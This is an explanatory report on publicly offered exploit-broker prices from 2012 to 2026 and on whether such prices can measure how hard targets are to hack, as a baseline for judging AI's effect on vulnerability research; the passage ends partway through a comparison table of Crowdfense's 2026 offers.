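# Exploit Prices as a Measure of How Hard Hacking Is

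## What is being sold, and who buys and sells it?

An exploit is code, or sometimes only a method, that uses a flaw in software or hardware to give an attacker some control over a device. The flaw is called a vulnerability or, informally, a bug. Governments use exploits to read the phones and computers of people they want to watch, and over the past twenty years a private industry has grown to supply them. Most of that industry works in secret, but a few brokers, such as Zerodium in the United States and Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, have published lists of what they will pay for working attacks on phones and other common products.

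Those lists, and a handful of sales revealed by courts and leaks, are among the few public dollar figures about hacking. The question is whether these prices measure how hard a target is to hack. The answer matters more now that AI systems find vulnerabilities and write exploits, because nobody can say how much easier they have made the work without knowing how hard it was before.

### One exploit, from discovery to patch

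Suppose a researcher working alone spends months reading the code that a popular phone uses to decode pictures in its messaging app. She finds that a picture with a malformed header makes the phone write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Nobody else, including the phone's maker, knows about this vulnerability. It is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

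At this stage she has little that a government could use. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) explains that the finder still has to learn whether the bug can do anything useful, whether the attack works every time or might alert the target, and whether it works on one version of the software or several. This takes testing, which is risky because each extra week gives the software's maker more time to find and patch the same bug. DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people in and around the trade, and by their account a zero-day exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work.

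If this works, the researcher's picture runs code of her choosing on any phone that receives it. This is a zero-click attack, because the phone decodes pictures on arrival and the owner does not have to touch anything. Brokers would offer less for a one-click attack, in which the owner has to open a link first.

Her code still runs only inside the messaging app, and the phone walls each app off from the rest of the system. To switch on the microphone or read other apps' data, an attacker needs a second exploit to get out of the app and perhaps a third to take over the core of the operating system. Exploits joined like this form an exploit chain, and a full chain goes from first contact to control of the device. Chains used to be a way of getting more out of a bug, but by 2025, according to DeSombre Bernsen, attackers often needed one to achieve anything against a modern, enterprise-grade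 system. An exploit for getting out of the app may not work with an entry point that somebody else has found.

The researcher, like many others, has one link and knows nobody in government. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that sellers without recent government colleagues struggle even to find the real buyers. So she goes to a broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers* describes the process at one broker, Crowdfense. The researcher submits her work, and the broker's staff review it with her. If it passes, they sign a contract, test the code and settle the payment. Crowdfense's own announcement of the platform adds a stage for follow-up and maintenance, because the broker wants the exploit to keep working after the sale.

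The contract also has to settle who else may have the exploit. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that an exclusive exploit goes to one client and costs more, while a non-exclusive one goes to several and costs less. A client who shares an exploit with strangers has a reason to use it quickly, before one of them gets caught using it and ruins it for the rest. Exclusivity is also hard to verify, because two researchers sometimes find the same bug independently, which specialists call rediscovery or a bug collision. A buyer who sees its exploit in other hands cannot tell whether that happened or the seller cheated.

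The broker might sell the exploit to a government agency whose own hackers fit it into a chain, or to a spyware vendor, a firm that sells governments tools for infecting and monitoring devices, with the exploits included. An exploit only provides access to the phone, so the vendor has to add the program that copies messages off it and the servers that control that program.

The attack may go unnoticed for years. Then a security team examining a journalist's phone finds traces of it and tells the maker, which releases a patch. Once the maker knows about the bug, the zero-day becomes an n-day, a disclosed vulnerability that can still be exploited on unpatched phones. An n-day can still be useful. Smeets notes that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies rely mainly on known exploits, and some sellers find ways around a patch to keep their customers supplied.

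Besides fixing the bug, the maker may change the phone in ways that make whole classes of attack more difficult, including attacks that use bugs nobody has found yet. This is called hardening. For example, the phone can decode pictures in a sealed-off part of the system, or handle memory so that writing past the end of a block stops the program. Hardening is one reason a single exploit is seldom enough to complete an attack.

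### Four things that carry a price

Money changes hands at several points along this path, and "the price of a zero-day" could refer to any of them.

A buyer can pay for the flaw alone. This is roughly how a bug bounty works: a software maker pays a reward for a vulnerability reported to it so that it can fix the flaw. The report has to show that the bug is real and serious, but it usually doesn't have to include an attack that works silently on ten versions of a phone. The Zero Day Initiative, owned by the security company Trend Micro, also buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers and passes them to the software makers for patching.

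A component exploit is one working link in a chain. The invented researcher sold one, and Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, also sold components, having stolen eight from his employer. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* calls them "cyber-exploit components" and says that the contracts covered an initial sale plus periodic payments for support. A component sold with support is a slightly different product from the component alone, and a price by itself doesn't show which was sold.

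A full chain is the complete attack. In March 2025 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, asked for exploits against the messaging service Telegram. SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits* reports separate offers for a one-click attack, a zero-click attack and a full chain, with the top offer for the full chain eight times that for the one-click attack. The firm's post did not define "full chain". SecurityWeek took it to mean control of the whole device and not only of Telegram, which is probably what the firm meant. The broker added that the price would depend on an exploit's limitations and on how much control it gave.

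The last of the four is access, where the customer never owns an exploit. A government pays a spyware vendor to be able to infect a number of phones, and the vendor supplies whatever exploits that takes. DeSombre Bernsen describes these deals as "black-box" arrangements in which the contractor guarantees to maintain the product for a set period. If the phone's maker patches the exploit chain, the vendor has to find another, so the price of access has to cover replacements as well as software, servers and staff. Criminals known as initial access brokers also sell ways into company networks, often just a guessed or stolen password rather than an exploit.

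Some deals do not fit neatly into any of these. DeSombre Bernsen mentions subscriptions in which a client pays a flat yearly fee for everything a company finds, so outsiders cannot work out the price of each exploit.

### The buyers and sellers

Independent researchers find many of the zero-days. The experts DeSombre Bernsen consulted guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find zero-days and write exploits for them, and that perhaps a few hundred could become really good at it with training. Independent researchers have what she calls a "feast-or-famine" income, with one or two large sales a year and long gaps between them.

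Brokers buy exploits from these people and sell them to governments. Vupen, a French company that opened in 2004, found vulnerabilities in major software and sold them to police and intelligence agencies. It closed in 2015 and its founders started Zerodium, which bought exploits from outside researchers and was the first company to publish a full price chart. Zerodium appears to have shut in early 2025, when SecurityWeek found its social media posts gone and its website reduced to a single page with an encryption key. Crowdfense, which TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes as a high-end broker, is still buying. Its director said "This is not a 'dark market' anymore" when the company launched its submission platform.

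Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a Russian company. SecurityWeek describes its customers as exclusively Russian, both government and private. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the company and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold stolen American exploits to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions also covered a company in the United Arab Emirates that the Treasury says Zelenyuk controls.

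The exploits in that case came from Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris. Trenchant writes exploits itself and sells them directly to the US government and its allies, with no public price list. Its history includes L3Harris's 2018 purchase and subsequent merger of two Australian firms, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, according to Kim Zetter's article in Zero Day, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams was Trenchant's general manager by the time the FBI caught him. At one point he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, so the Russian firm had apparently passed it on.

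Larger contractors often hire boutique firms and individuals for work they cannot do themselves, and an exploit may pass through several middlemen, each adding a margin, before it reaches a government. A former official of the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a customer may pay seven to ten times what an uninformed researcher received for the same bug.

The best-known spyware vendor is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose product, Pegasus, infects phones. Another vendor, Intellexa, sells a rival product called Predator. The US government imposed restrictions on NSO in 2021 and sanctions on Intellexa in 2024. These firms buy exploits and also develop their own, then sell customers access to phones.

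Software makers also buy exploits, through bounties, but unlike other buyers they pay to make the exploits worthless. Leaked and outdated exploits end up on criminal forums. ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, an overview from a cryptocurrency news site, describes Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that turned up in 2026. Spies had used it before thieves planted it on fake cryptocurrency sites.

Most of these routes end with a government, and governments also make their own exploits. CIA files that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017 listed fourteen exploits for Apple's iPhone software, and Smeets notes that the agency had bought four of them.

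### Why anyone would look to prices

On 8 September 2026 Microsoft released fixes for at least 974 vulnerabilities, by far its largest batch ever, and gave AI part of the credit, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. A batch this large suggests that people are finding flaws faster, but it is little help in estimating how much easier it has become to build a full chain against an up-to-date phone. That change is the AI uplift, the difference between what a hacking task takes with AI and what it takes without. Estimating it requires a decent figure for what the task takes without AI.

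Intelligence agencies presumably know how hard hacking is, because they employ people who write exploits and see how long the work takes and how often it fails, but they keep that to themselves. The US government has a process for deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret or tell the maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* shows commentators arguing over that process in 2017 with very little evidence about how long a secret bug stays secret. Leaks like the CIA's reveal a small part of what the agencies know, years late.

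Lillian Ablon, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, opened a talk on her own study by calling the public work on zero-days "sparse" (Ablon 2017, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*). She and her colleague Andy Bogart had obtained a private collection of exploits, whereas earlier studies had used manufactured data or bugs submitted for bounties, according to The Intercept (2017). RAND found that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, that a quarter did not survive eighteen months, and that severe vulnerabilities were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones. In a year, outsiders found and disclosed almost 6 percent of a given stockpile. These results are valuable, but exploit lifetimes don't show how hard bugs are to find, because an easy one can go unnoticed for years if nobody looks for it.

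According to DeSombre Bernsen's summary, Google attributed about half of the zero-days it saw in real attacks in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors with government customers. Nobody knows how many others were used without being detected.

Prices are a possible third source, and anyone can read them, but they come in several kinds. A list price is the sum a broker publicly says it will pay, normally preceded by "up to", and nobody may ever have collected it. A realised price is what a buyer paid in a documented sale. An access price is what a government pays to infect a target or read its data. The production cost covers the labour, computing and failed attempts that went into making a working exploit, whatever it later sold for. For the same iPhone exploit chain, all four figures could be accurate and still differ by millions of dollars.

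Production cost bears most directly on difficulty, but outsiders hardly ever see it. The question is whether the visible prices follow it closely enough to show which targets are harder, and by how much. If they do, someone with no security clearance could use prices from before AI systems began finding vulnerabilities as the baseline without AI, and judge AI's effect against it.

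## Why would a price reveal how hard a hack is?

The idea of measuring security by price is older than the brokers' public lists, and it began as a way to sell better software. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that customers would pay for secure products if they could tell which ones were secure. They already bought firewalls because they understood the difference between having one and not having one, but even experts had only crude rules of thumb for comparing rival products. Schechter proposed ranking products by their "cost to break", defined as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". This expected cost includes failed attempts, and it is the cost to the most efficient attacker, who may be far better than the average one.

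Schechter took the measure from cryptography, where people judge a cipher by what an adversary would have to spend to break it with the cheapest tools and the best known methods. In his example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100, as long as the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Such an estimate is much harder to make for a whole operating system, so he proposed offering money and seeing who came forward.

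Suppose a company pays $100 for a working exploit against a rival's product. The seller would presumably have taken $100 from a criminal too, so the rival product's cost to break is at most $100. For its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and fixes each one. When the reports stop, it can claim that the product's cost to break is at least the reward, because anyone able to find a bug for less would have reported it for a profit.

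A large fixed reward would overpay for easy bugs, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. The tester who can find the next bug most cheaply can't wait long to claim the reward, because a competitor will do so once it covers their costs. The company ends up paying something between the cheapest tester's cost and the second-cheapest tester's.

In *Bug Auctions* (2004), Ozment recast this scheme as an auction with many sellers and one buyer. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by a dollar an hour (Ozment writes "$1/day", but his figures only work with an hourly rise). After two months of reports and fixes, fourteen days pass without a new report, the reward reaches $436, and the company releases its product. Ozment added that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, since it also has to cover the tester's risk and the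 trouble of selling. The maker also never hears about a bug that is worth more on the black market than the reward. Schechter expected the maker to become the only buyer that mattered, because testers would be afraid to sell to criminals and anyone holding a black-market bug could earn a second payment by reporting it. That argument is much weaker when the rival bidder is a government offering a contract.

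The same reasoning applies to a broker's price list. If a broker offers up to $1 million for an exploit and somebody collects the full sum, the cost to break is probably no more than $1 million. If the offer stands for a year and nobody collects, the cost is probably higher. Brokers rarely announce which has happened, so an outsider can't tell whether a list price is an upper or lower bound.

Schechter's doctoral thesis called his measure the "market price of vulnerability". *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a poster Schechter co-wrote, separated the strength of a product from the risk of running it. Strength is the expected cost of finding a vulnerability, while risk also depends on factors such as the number of potential adversaries. An open-market price responds to both, because more adversaries usually means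 more buyers.

### Betting on bugs

Security can also be priced in ways other than rewards and exploit sales. In *Vulnerability markets*, a talk at a hacker congress in Germany in December 2005, Böhme described the trade in vulnerabilities as "neither structured nor liquid". He imagined Standard & Poor's quoting a daily "kernel hardness index" (the kernel is the core of an operating system). Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) discussed a paper of his that compared five kinds of market.

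A bug challenge offers a standing reward, and a bug auction offers one that rises over time. The software's maker has to set up either one, as Miller (2007) pointed out in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, so they cover only the makers who want to take part. The brokers in Böhme's survey, such as iDefense, paid researchers for reports and shared them with subscribers. A year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for one report. Cyber-insurance premiums are prices too, but they depend on what the customer stands to lose as well as on the software.

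The fifth kind, the exploit derivative, is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a particular security event happens by a particular date. A researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat gave an example in 2016. Mallory has reviewed a plug-in for the website software WordPress and thinks it has no exploitable flaws. For $10, she sells Carlos a contract that pays him $100 if anyone reports one within a year. Carlos looks after about a hundred small websites and wants the contract because he would have to spend time on every one of them if the plug-in needed an emergency update. Then Eve, who has fixed many bugs in the plug-in, offers the same contract for $5. Mallory can buy Eve's contract to cover her own and keep the $5 difference whether or not anyone reports a flaw.

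If enough people trade like this, the price settles near what informed people believe. A $5 price for a $100 payout implies a chance of about 5 percent that someone will publish a bug within the year, or slightly less, since Carlos is willing to pay extra for protection. Researchers who find a bug can buy contracts, publish the bug and collect the payout. Miller saw a problem with this. If David Litchfield, known for finding flaws in Oracle's databases, started buying Oracle contracts, other traders would notice and copy him, which would cut his profit. The copying would also push up the price, which would be quite useful to outside observers.

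Böhme concluded that derivatives and insurance were both acceptable, though derivatives gave a timelier signal and insurance had the drawback of transaction costs. He presented this as a starting point for discussion. But derivatives have a serious limitation as a measure of difficulty, because their price is a probability and doesn't translate directly into a cost. A low probability might mean that the software is hard to break or that nobody is trying. And because the contract pays on publication, a bug that a researcher quietly sells to a government doesn't affect the price unless somebody later discovers it.

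Practitioners had other doubts. In December 2008 a poster with finance training, signing as BEES INC, told the Dailydave security mailing list that nobody could write futures or options without an open market in zero-days. The poster thought such a market was unlikely because buyers and exploit writers each gain by hiding the going rate from the other. BEES INC added that derivatives need standard goods and no two zero-days are alike. The first objection applies to options on the price of an exploit, but Böhme's contracts pay out on an event and don't need a last traded price. The second is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide what counts as a vulnerability. sirdarckcat suggested hiding a "flag" on a test machine, so that capturing it would settle the bet.

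Kesan and Hayes's *Bugs in the Market* included vulnerability derivatives in a 2016 proposal for a legal, transparent market, and *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* (2018) described futures on whether someone will find a vulnerability or fix a bug. People have also traded on cyber incidents in prediction markets. Security Boulevard's *Hacking for Fun, Profit—and Now, Wagers* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether the thief who robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, would return at least half of the stolen ether by a set date. The article notes that a hacker can bet on an outcome he controls, though it doesn't claim that this one did. Such a contract is about the thief's intentions, so its price doesn't measure how hard Bybit was to rob.

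### A floor and a ceiling

The price of the exploit itself can fall anywhere between two limits. The lower limit, the seller's floor, is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If an attempt costs $400,000 in labour and computing, and one in four produces a working exploit, a seller pays for four attempts per success on average, so the floor is $1.6 million. Anyone who regularly sells for less will lose money.

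The upper limit on an exploit's price is the most a buyer would pay for it. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated a version of this limit for a thief who uses one secret exploit on victim after victim. Each theft brings an expected profit, which is the expected loot minus the expected punishment, but it also risks exposing the exploit, so that defenders patch it. With a 10 percent chance of exposure per theft, the thief can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 thefts, because each theft can happen only if the exploit survived all the earlier ones. In general, the exploit is worth the expected profit per theft divided by the chance of exposure per theft, so doubling the chance of exposure halves the value.

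A government buyer can make the same calculation by month. If an exploit is worth $200,000 a month to it, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that the exploit becomes useless because the maker patches the bug or someone else rediscovers it, the most the buyer should pay is $200,000 divided by 0.1, or $2 million. That puts the price between $1.6 million and $2 million.

These numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. A loss rate of 10 percent a month is high, because RAND's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, which implies a rate closer to 1 percent a month. The calculation also ignores interest and the cost of using the exploit. The table shows what happens when AI changes one or both sides, while success stays at one in four and value at $200,000 a month.

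| Illustrative case | Cost per attempt | Monthly chance of loss | Seller's floor | Buyer's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400,000 | 10% | $1.6M | $2M |
| Cheaper attempts and faster loss | $100,000 | 30% | $0.4M | $0.67M |
| Faster loss only | $400,000 | 30% | $1.6M | $0.67M |
| Cheaper attempts only | $100,000 | 10% | $0.4M | $2M |

In the second row, AI has cut the cost of producing exploits by a factor of four and has also helped other people find the same bugs sooner. Both limits fall, and trade continues at a lower price. The price drops by a factor of between 2.4 and 5, depending on where in each range the deals happened, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the cost fell.

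In the third row, AI has helped only the defenders, which is possible if software makers use it to find and fix their own bugs in batches like Microsoft's in September 2026. The ceiling drops below the floor and trade stops, though exploits cost as much to make as before. With these numbers the two limits meet at 12.5 percent a month, so even a modest rise, well short of 30 percent, is enough to stop trade. Demand dries up because exploits no longer last long enough to pay for themselves, but an outsider might conclude that they had become worthless because anyone could make one. (In practice heavy patching would probably also use up the easy bugs and raise the floor, which would widen the gap.) If a war then raised the exploit's value to the buyer above $480,000 a month, trade would start again at a price of at least $1.6 million, with no change in difficulty.

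In the last row, only the cost of an attempt falls, and the price may not move. A single seller facing a buyer who will pay up to $2 million has no reason to charge less because the work became cheaper. Only competition from other sellers pushes the price down towards the floor, and a secretive trade may have little of it.

Difficulty also affects the ceiling. Miller listed what determines a vulnerability's value, based partly on speculation and partly on talking to buyers. Most of the factors concern usefulness: how many people run the software, whether it is on by default, whether the victim has to do something, how reliable the attack is and how many versions it works on. The list also includes the difficulty of finding the bug, as a stand-in for how long it will take someone else to find it. So a harder bug costs the seller more and tends to last longer for the buyer, which raises both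 limits. This is the best theoretical reason to expect prices to follow difficulty, but it works only if the other factors stay roughly constant. They don't when comparing an exploit for a phone that a billion people carry with one for an obscure server.

Buyers also differ in the most they would pay for the same exploit. Schechter and Smith contrast a thief who robs one victim at a time with one who automates the attack and hits thousands before anyone can patch. The second steals more at once but is much easier to detect. An intelligence agency that uses an exploit on a dozen chosen phones can keep the monthly chance of losing it low, and can pay more for that reason alone.

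### Why prices drift away from costs

In an ordinary market with many buyers and sellers, a product's price ends up close to the cost of making it. The exploit trade lacks most of the conditions that make this happen, and even finding a buyer is hard. Miller, who had tried to sell two exploits himself, complained that there was no central place to find buyers, so a researcher had to cold-call companies and hope to reach the right person. He collected published estimates suggesting that a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer could be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. Sales through one broker usually took one or two months and occasionally more than four, and a patch or even an unrelated update could make the exploit worthless at any moment. At a 10 percent monthly risk, an exploit has about a one-in-three chance of becoming worthless during a four-month sale.

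This puts the seller in a weak position. Her costs matter when she decides whether to start looking for a bug, but once she has a working exploit the money is already spent, and almost any offer is better than letting the exploit lose its value unsold. A single sale can therefore easily happen below cost. Over several years, low prices should drive sellers out unless they enjoy the work or have a salary from somewhere else.

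An exploit's price depends on whether the buyer gets exclusive use of it. If an exploit costs $1.6 million on average to produce and the seller has four customers, each needs to pay only $400,000. That equals the floor in the example where AI had cut costs by three quarters, so a person who saw only the price couldn't tell the two situations apart. The first exploit price that Financial Cryptography held up, half in jest, as a measure of security had a similar problem. The exploit, for a serious Windows flaw, cost $4,000 at the end of 2005, but two or three Russian groups were apparently selling it to anyone with cash, so $4,000 was the price of a copy. Paying extra for exclusivity doesn't guarantee it. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities, told a reporter: "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

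Legal risk raises the price of an exploit, however hard the target is to hack. *Deciphering Bug Hunters*, an economic analysis of the people who find these flaws, argues that they choose between legal, grey and criminal markets according to the price, the legality of the deal and the role of intermediaries. A seller who risks prison will want more money for the same code, as would anyone considering selling to Operation Zero after the American sanctions of 2026. Safety has the opposite effect. In Miller's time, plenty of researchers sold to the established programmes that bought bugs for patching because they paid quickly and safely, even though by his account they paid orders of magnitude less than a researcher might get elsewhere.

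Buyers also have alternatives. Schechter and Smith note that an organisation's cheapest weaknesses may be its staff or how its systems are set up, and that an insider can often break in more cheaply than any outsider. Governments can use n-days too. A buyer has little reason to pay $2 million for an exploit if a $300,000 bribe would get the same messages, so exploit prices could fall because bribery or stolen passwords became cheaper. A high price for a phone exploit can also mislead, because it is an estimate of what it costs to break the phone's software, and the owner's messages may be available for much less through a cloud account with a weak password.

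Finally, a buyer can't inspect an exploit without more or less receiving it. Miller gave the example of a researcher who says only that she has a reliable attack on a certain file-transfer program, that it needs no password, and that the flaw is a stack overflow (a common kind of memory error). A competent buyer could search the small amount of code that runs before the password check, find the bug and pay nothing. Even naming the first vulnerable version may reveal the bug, because the buyer can look at what changed in that version. If she reveals nothing, the buyer will offer less because the exploit might be unreliable or might not exist. In 2005 someone listed a Microsoft Excel flaw on eBay, and bidding had reached about $1,200 when the listing came down. Miller wondered how the seller could have proved to the winner that the bug was real without revealing it.

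He suggested that the two sides meet in person. The buyer would install a clean system on the seller's computer, the seller would break into it over a direct cable, and then she would take the computer home. This is slow and expensive, and a seller with tampered hardware could still cheat. The usual solution is a trusted third party, and acting as one is part of a broker's job. The seller has to hand over her work before she is paid, so the broker's reputation affects how much she will accept. The broker's fee for taking on the risk becomes part of what the government pays.

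## What have brokers publicly offered to pay, and how have the offers moved?

Brokers publish price lists to attract sellers, while their customers pay on different terms. Zerodium published a price list for researchers in 2015. That year Chaouki Bekrar, who ran the company, said its customers paid at least $500,000 a year to subscribe to its vulnerabilities, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*.

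Before that list, outsiders had little price information except a chart that Forbes printed in March 2012. Its reporter Andy Greenberg gave price ranges for nine kinds of software, from $5,000 to $30,000 for Adobe Reader up to $100,000 to $250,000 for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. These were estimates, and no buyer had promised to pay them. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats several of the ranges and warns that they may not reflect the true market, since many expensive sales probably happen in closely vetted groups.

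### The record from 2012 to 2026

The table below follows the offers from that chart to the summer of 2026. Each figure is the highest sum offered unless the table shows a range. The early Zerodium figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation of about 150 prices with links to press coverage.

The compilation is useful but careless in places. It lists Zerodium's increase to $1.5 million for an iPhone exploit twice, a year apart. It also lists a $2 million Android offer for January 2019. The table omits this offer because it is hard to reconcile with Zerodium's announcement that September that it was offering more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time, and with press reports that the top Android category was new. The table also omits a supposed cut in Operation Zero's offer from $20 million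 to $2.5 million in August 2025, because the TechCrunch article that the compiler cites reports no such cut. The article is about a start-up, Advanced Security Solutions, which was itself offering $20 million.

| Date | Who | iPhone | Android | Other targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2012 | Forbes (estimates) | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | Windows $60,000–120,000 | *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* |
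| Nov 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | Word or Excel $100,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Sept 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5M | – | – | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Aug 2017 | Zerodium | $1.5M | – | Messaging apps $500,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | – | – | Budget for the whole programme $10M | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | – | WhatsApp or iMessage $1M | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
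| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3M | $3M | – | SecurityWeek |
| Sept 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | $2.5M | WhatsApp or iMessage $1.5M | Paganini (2019) |
| Sept 2023 | Operation Zero | $20M | $20M | Firewalls $200,000; Word $150,000 | Paganini (2023) |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7M | $5M | Attack by text message $9M | SecurityWeek |
| Mar 2025 | Operation Zero | – | – | Telegram $4M | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
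| Aug 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20M for any smartphone | Same offer | – | TechCrunch, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $7M | $5M | Cisco or Fortinet firewall $100,000 | TrendAI |
| July 2026 | IRIS C2 | Up to $7M, target unspecified | Same offer | – | KrebsOnSecurity |

Zerodium's last price list barely differed from its 2019 one. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reported that it still offered $2.5 million for Android exploits and $2 million for iPhone exploits. The firm appears to have closed in early 2025 and almost certainly no longer buys exploits. In spring 2026, TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* listed its prices under "historical reference" and described them as the last known.

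China once had public price lists too. A project called Nvwa posted one on its website, now defunct, and in April 2020 announced a longer list of targets and "very generous" bonuses. TrendAI reproduces an archived screenshot of the list, mainly to show that flaws in network equipment cost much less than exploits for phones and computers. According to TrendAI, recent changes in regulation have pushed most such Chinese programmes out of public view, so nearly all the offers on record since then come from brokers in the West, the Gulf and Russia.

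Crowdfense therefore had the only detailed price list from an established broker that TrendAI could consult in 2026. Its phone and browser prices matched those that SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* had reported two years earlier, except for one missing entry. In 2024 Crowdfense offered up to $9 million for a zero-click full chain that arrived by SMS or MMS, but the highest price in TrendAI's version is $7 million. Either Crowdfense had withdrawn the offer or TrendAI left it out.

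### How fast the iPhone offer rose

The longest series of price figures is for the iPhone. They rose 28-fold, from $250,000 in 2012 to $7 million in 2024, which is compound growth of about 32 percent a year. Other start and end points give very different rates.

| From | To | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, Mar 2012, $250,000 | Crowdfense, 2024, $7M | ×28 | 32% |
| Forbes, Mar 2012, $250,000 | Operation Zero, Sept 2023, $20M | ×80 | 46% |
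| Zerodium, Nov 2015, $500,000 | Zerodium, Jan 2019, $2M | ×4 | 55% |
| Zerodium, Nov 2015, $500,000 | Zerodium, Sept 2019, $2M | ×4 | 44% |
| Zerodium, Sept 2019, $2M | Zerodium, Sept 2023, $2M | None | 0% |
| Crowdfense, 2019, $3M | Crowdfense, 2024, $7M | ×2.3 | 18% |

The best-known attempt to measure the trend is probably *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, which Dellago, Simpson and Woods presented at a workshop on the economics of information security in 2022. According to the anonymous compiler, it found that the maximum prices brokers advertised rose by about 44 percent a year. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), an interactive calculator on the same website, uses that rate only for the years before 2020 and a lower rate after that. Both accounts of the study are second-hand and come from a site with known mistakes, so the 44 percent figure is plausible but not established.

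Zerodium's iPhone offer did grow by 44 percent a year between November 2015 and September 2019. The agreement may be a coincidence, because measuring only to January 2019, when the offer reached $2 million, gives 55 percent. The brokers' price lists are also consistent with slower growth after 2020. Zerodium didn't raise its iPhone offer in its last years, and Crowdfense's grew by 18 percent a year. If the 2015–2019 trend had continued, the iPhone offer would have been over $10 million by 2024.

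Inflation accounts for little of the long rise. American consumer prices went up by a little over a third between 2012 and 2024, and adjusting for that lowers the annual rise from 32 percent to about 29. Inflation matters more for an offer that stayed the same. Zerodium's $2 million offer lost about a sixth of its buying power between 2019 and 2023.

### Why the figures are not like for like

The offers in the table are for different products at different dates. PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* describes the $2.5 million Android offer of September 2019 as a new entry, for a zero-click full chain "with persistence", meaning that the attacker's foothold survives when the phone restarts. Persistence usually takes extra work, so Android's jump from $100,000 in 2015 to $2.5 million in 2019 partly reflects a change in the product. In the same update, Zerodium began pricing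 iPhone persistence techniques separately.

The same update affected offers for iPhone exploits differently depending on the type of attack. Paganini (2019), in *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*, reported a 50 percent rise for zero-click attacks on WhatsApp and iMessage without persistence. The offer for a zero-click iPhone chain stayed at $2 million, and 9to5Mac's *Exploit market ‘flooded’ with iOS vulnerabilities, driving down their value* (2019) noted that the offer for a one-click iPhone attack fell.

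Operation Zero's $20 million offer was the top of a range that started at $200,000. The range covered remote code execution (running the attacker's code from afar), privilege escalation (gaining more control once inside), sandbox escapes (getting past the restrictions that isolate an app) and full chains of such exploits. A researcher with only one link in a chain could have been offered something near $200,000 under the same announcement, so $20 million should not be treated as what Operation Zero pays for an iPhone exploit.

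The buyers differ too. Operation Zero wrote that its end user was, as always, a non-NATO country, so part of the gap between its $20 million and Crowdfense's $7 million may be a premium for the risk of selling to Operation Zero. The 2012 estimates assumed an exclusive sale of an exploit for the newest version of the target, which is fairly close to what later brokers asked for, but they came from a journalist rather than a buyer. The compiler starts the iPhone's price trend with a 2007 sale of an exploit for Linux, a different operating system that runs mostly on servers.

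A fairer comparison uses one broker and a narrowly defined product. Zerodium, for example, raised its offer for WhatsApp and iMessage exploits from $1 million to $1.5 million within eight months. For a zero-click attack on Windows, Zerodium in its last list and Crowdfense in early 2026 both offered $1 million, while Crowdfense's iPhone offer was three and a half times Zerodium's. If the two Windows entries describe roughly the same product, the rise in published prices was mainly a rise in prices for phone exploits.

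### Comparing targets within one list

Reading down a single list avoids most of these problems, because one buyer set all the prices at one time. This is how Crowdfense's offers compared in early 2026, as TrendAI compiled them:

| Target | Top offer | iPhone offer as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click full chain | $7M | 1 |
| Android, zero-click full chain | $5M | 1.4 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5M | 4.7 |
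| Windows, zero-click full chain | $1M | 7 |
| Word or Excel, running code | $500,000 | 14 |
| Apache or Microsoft web server, running code | $500,000 | 14 |
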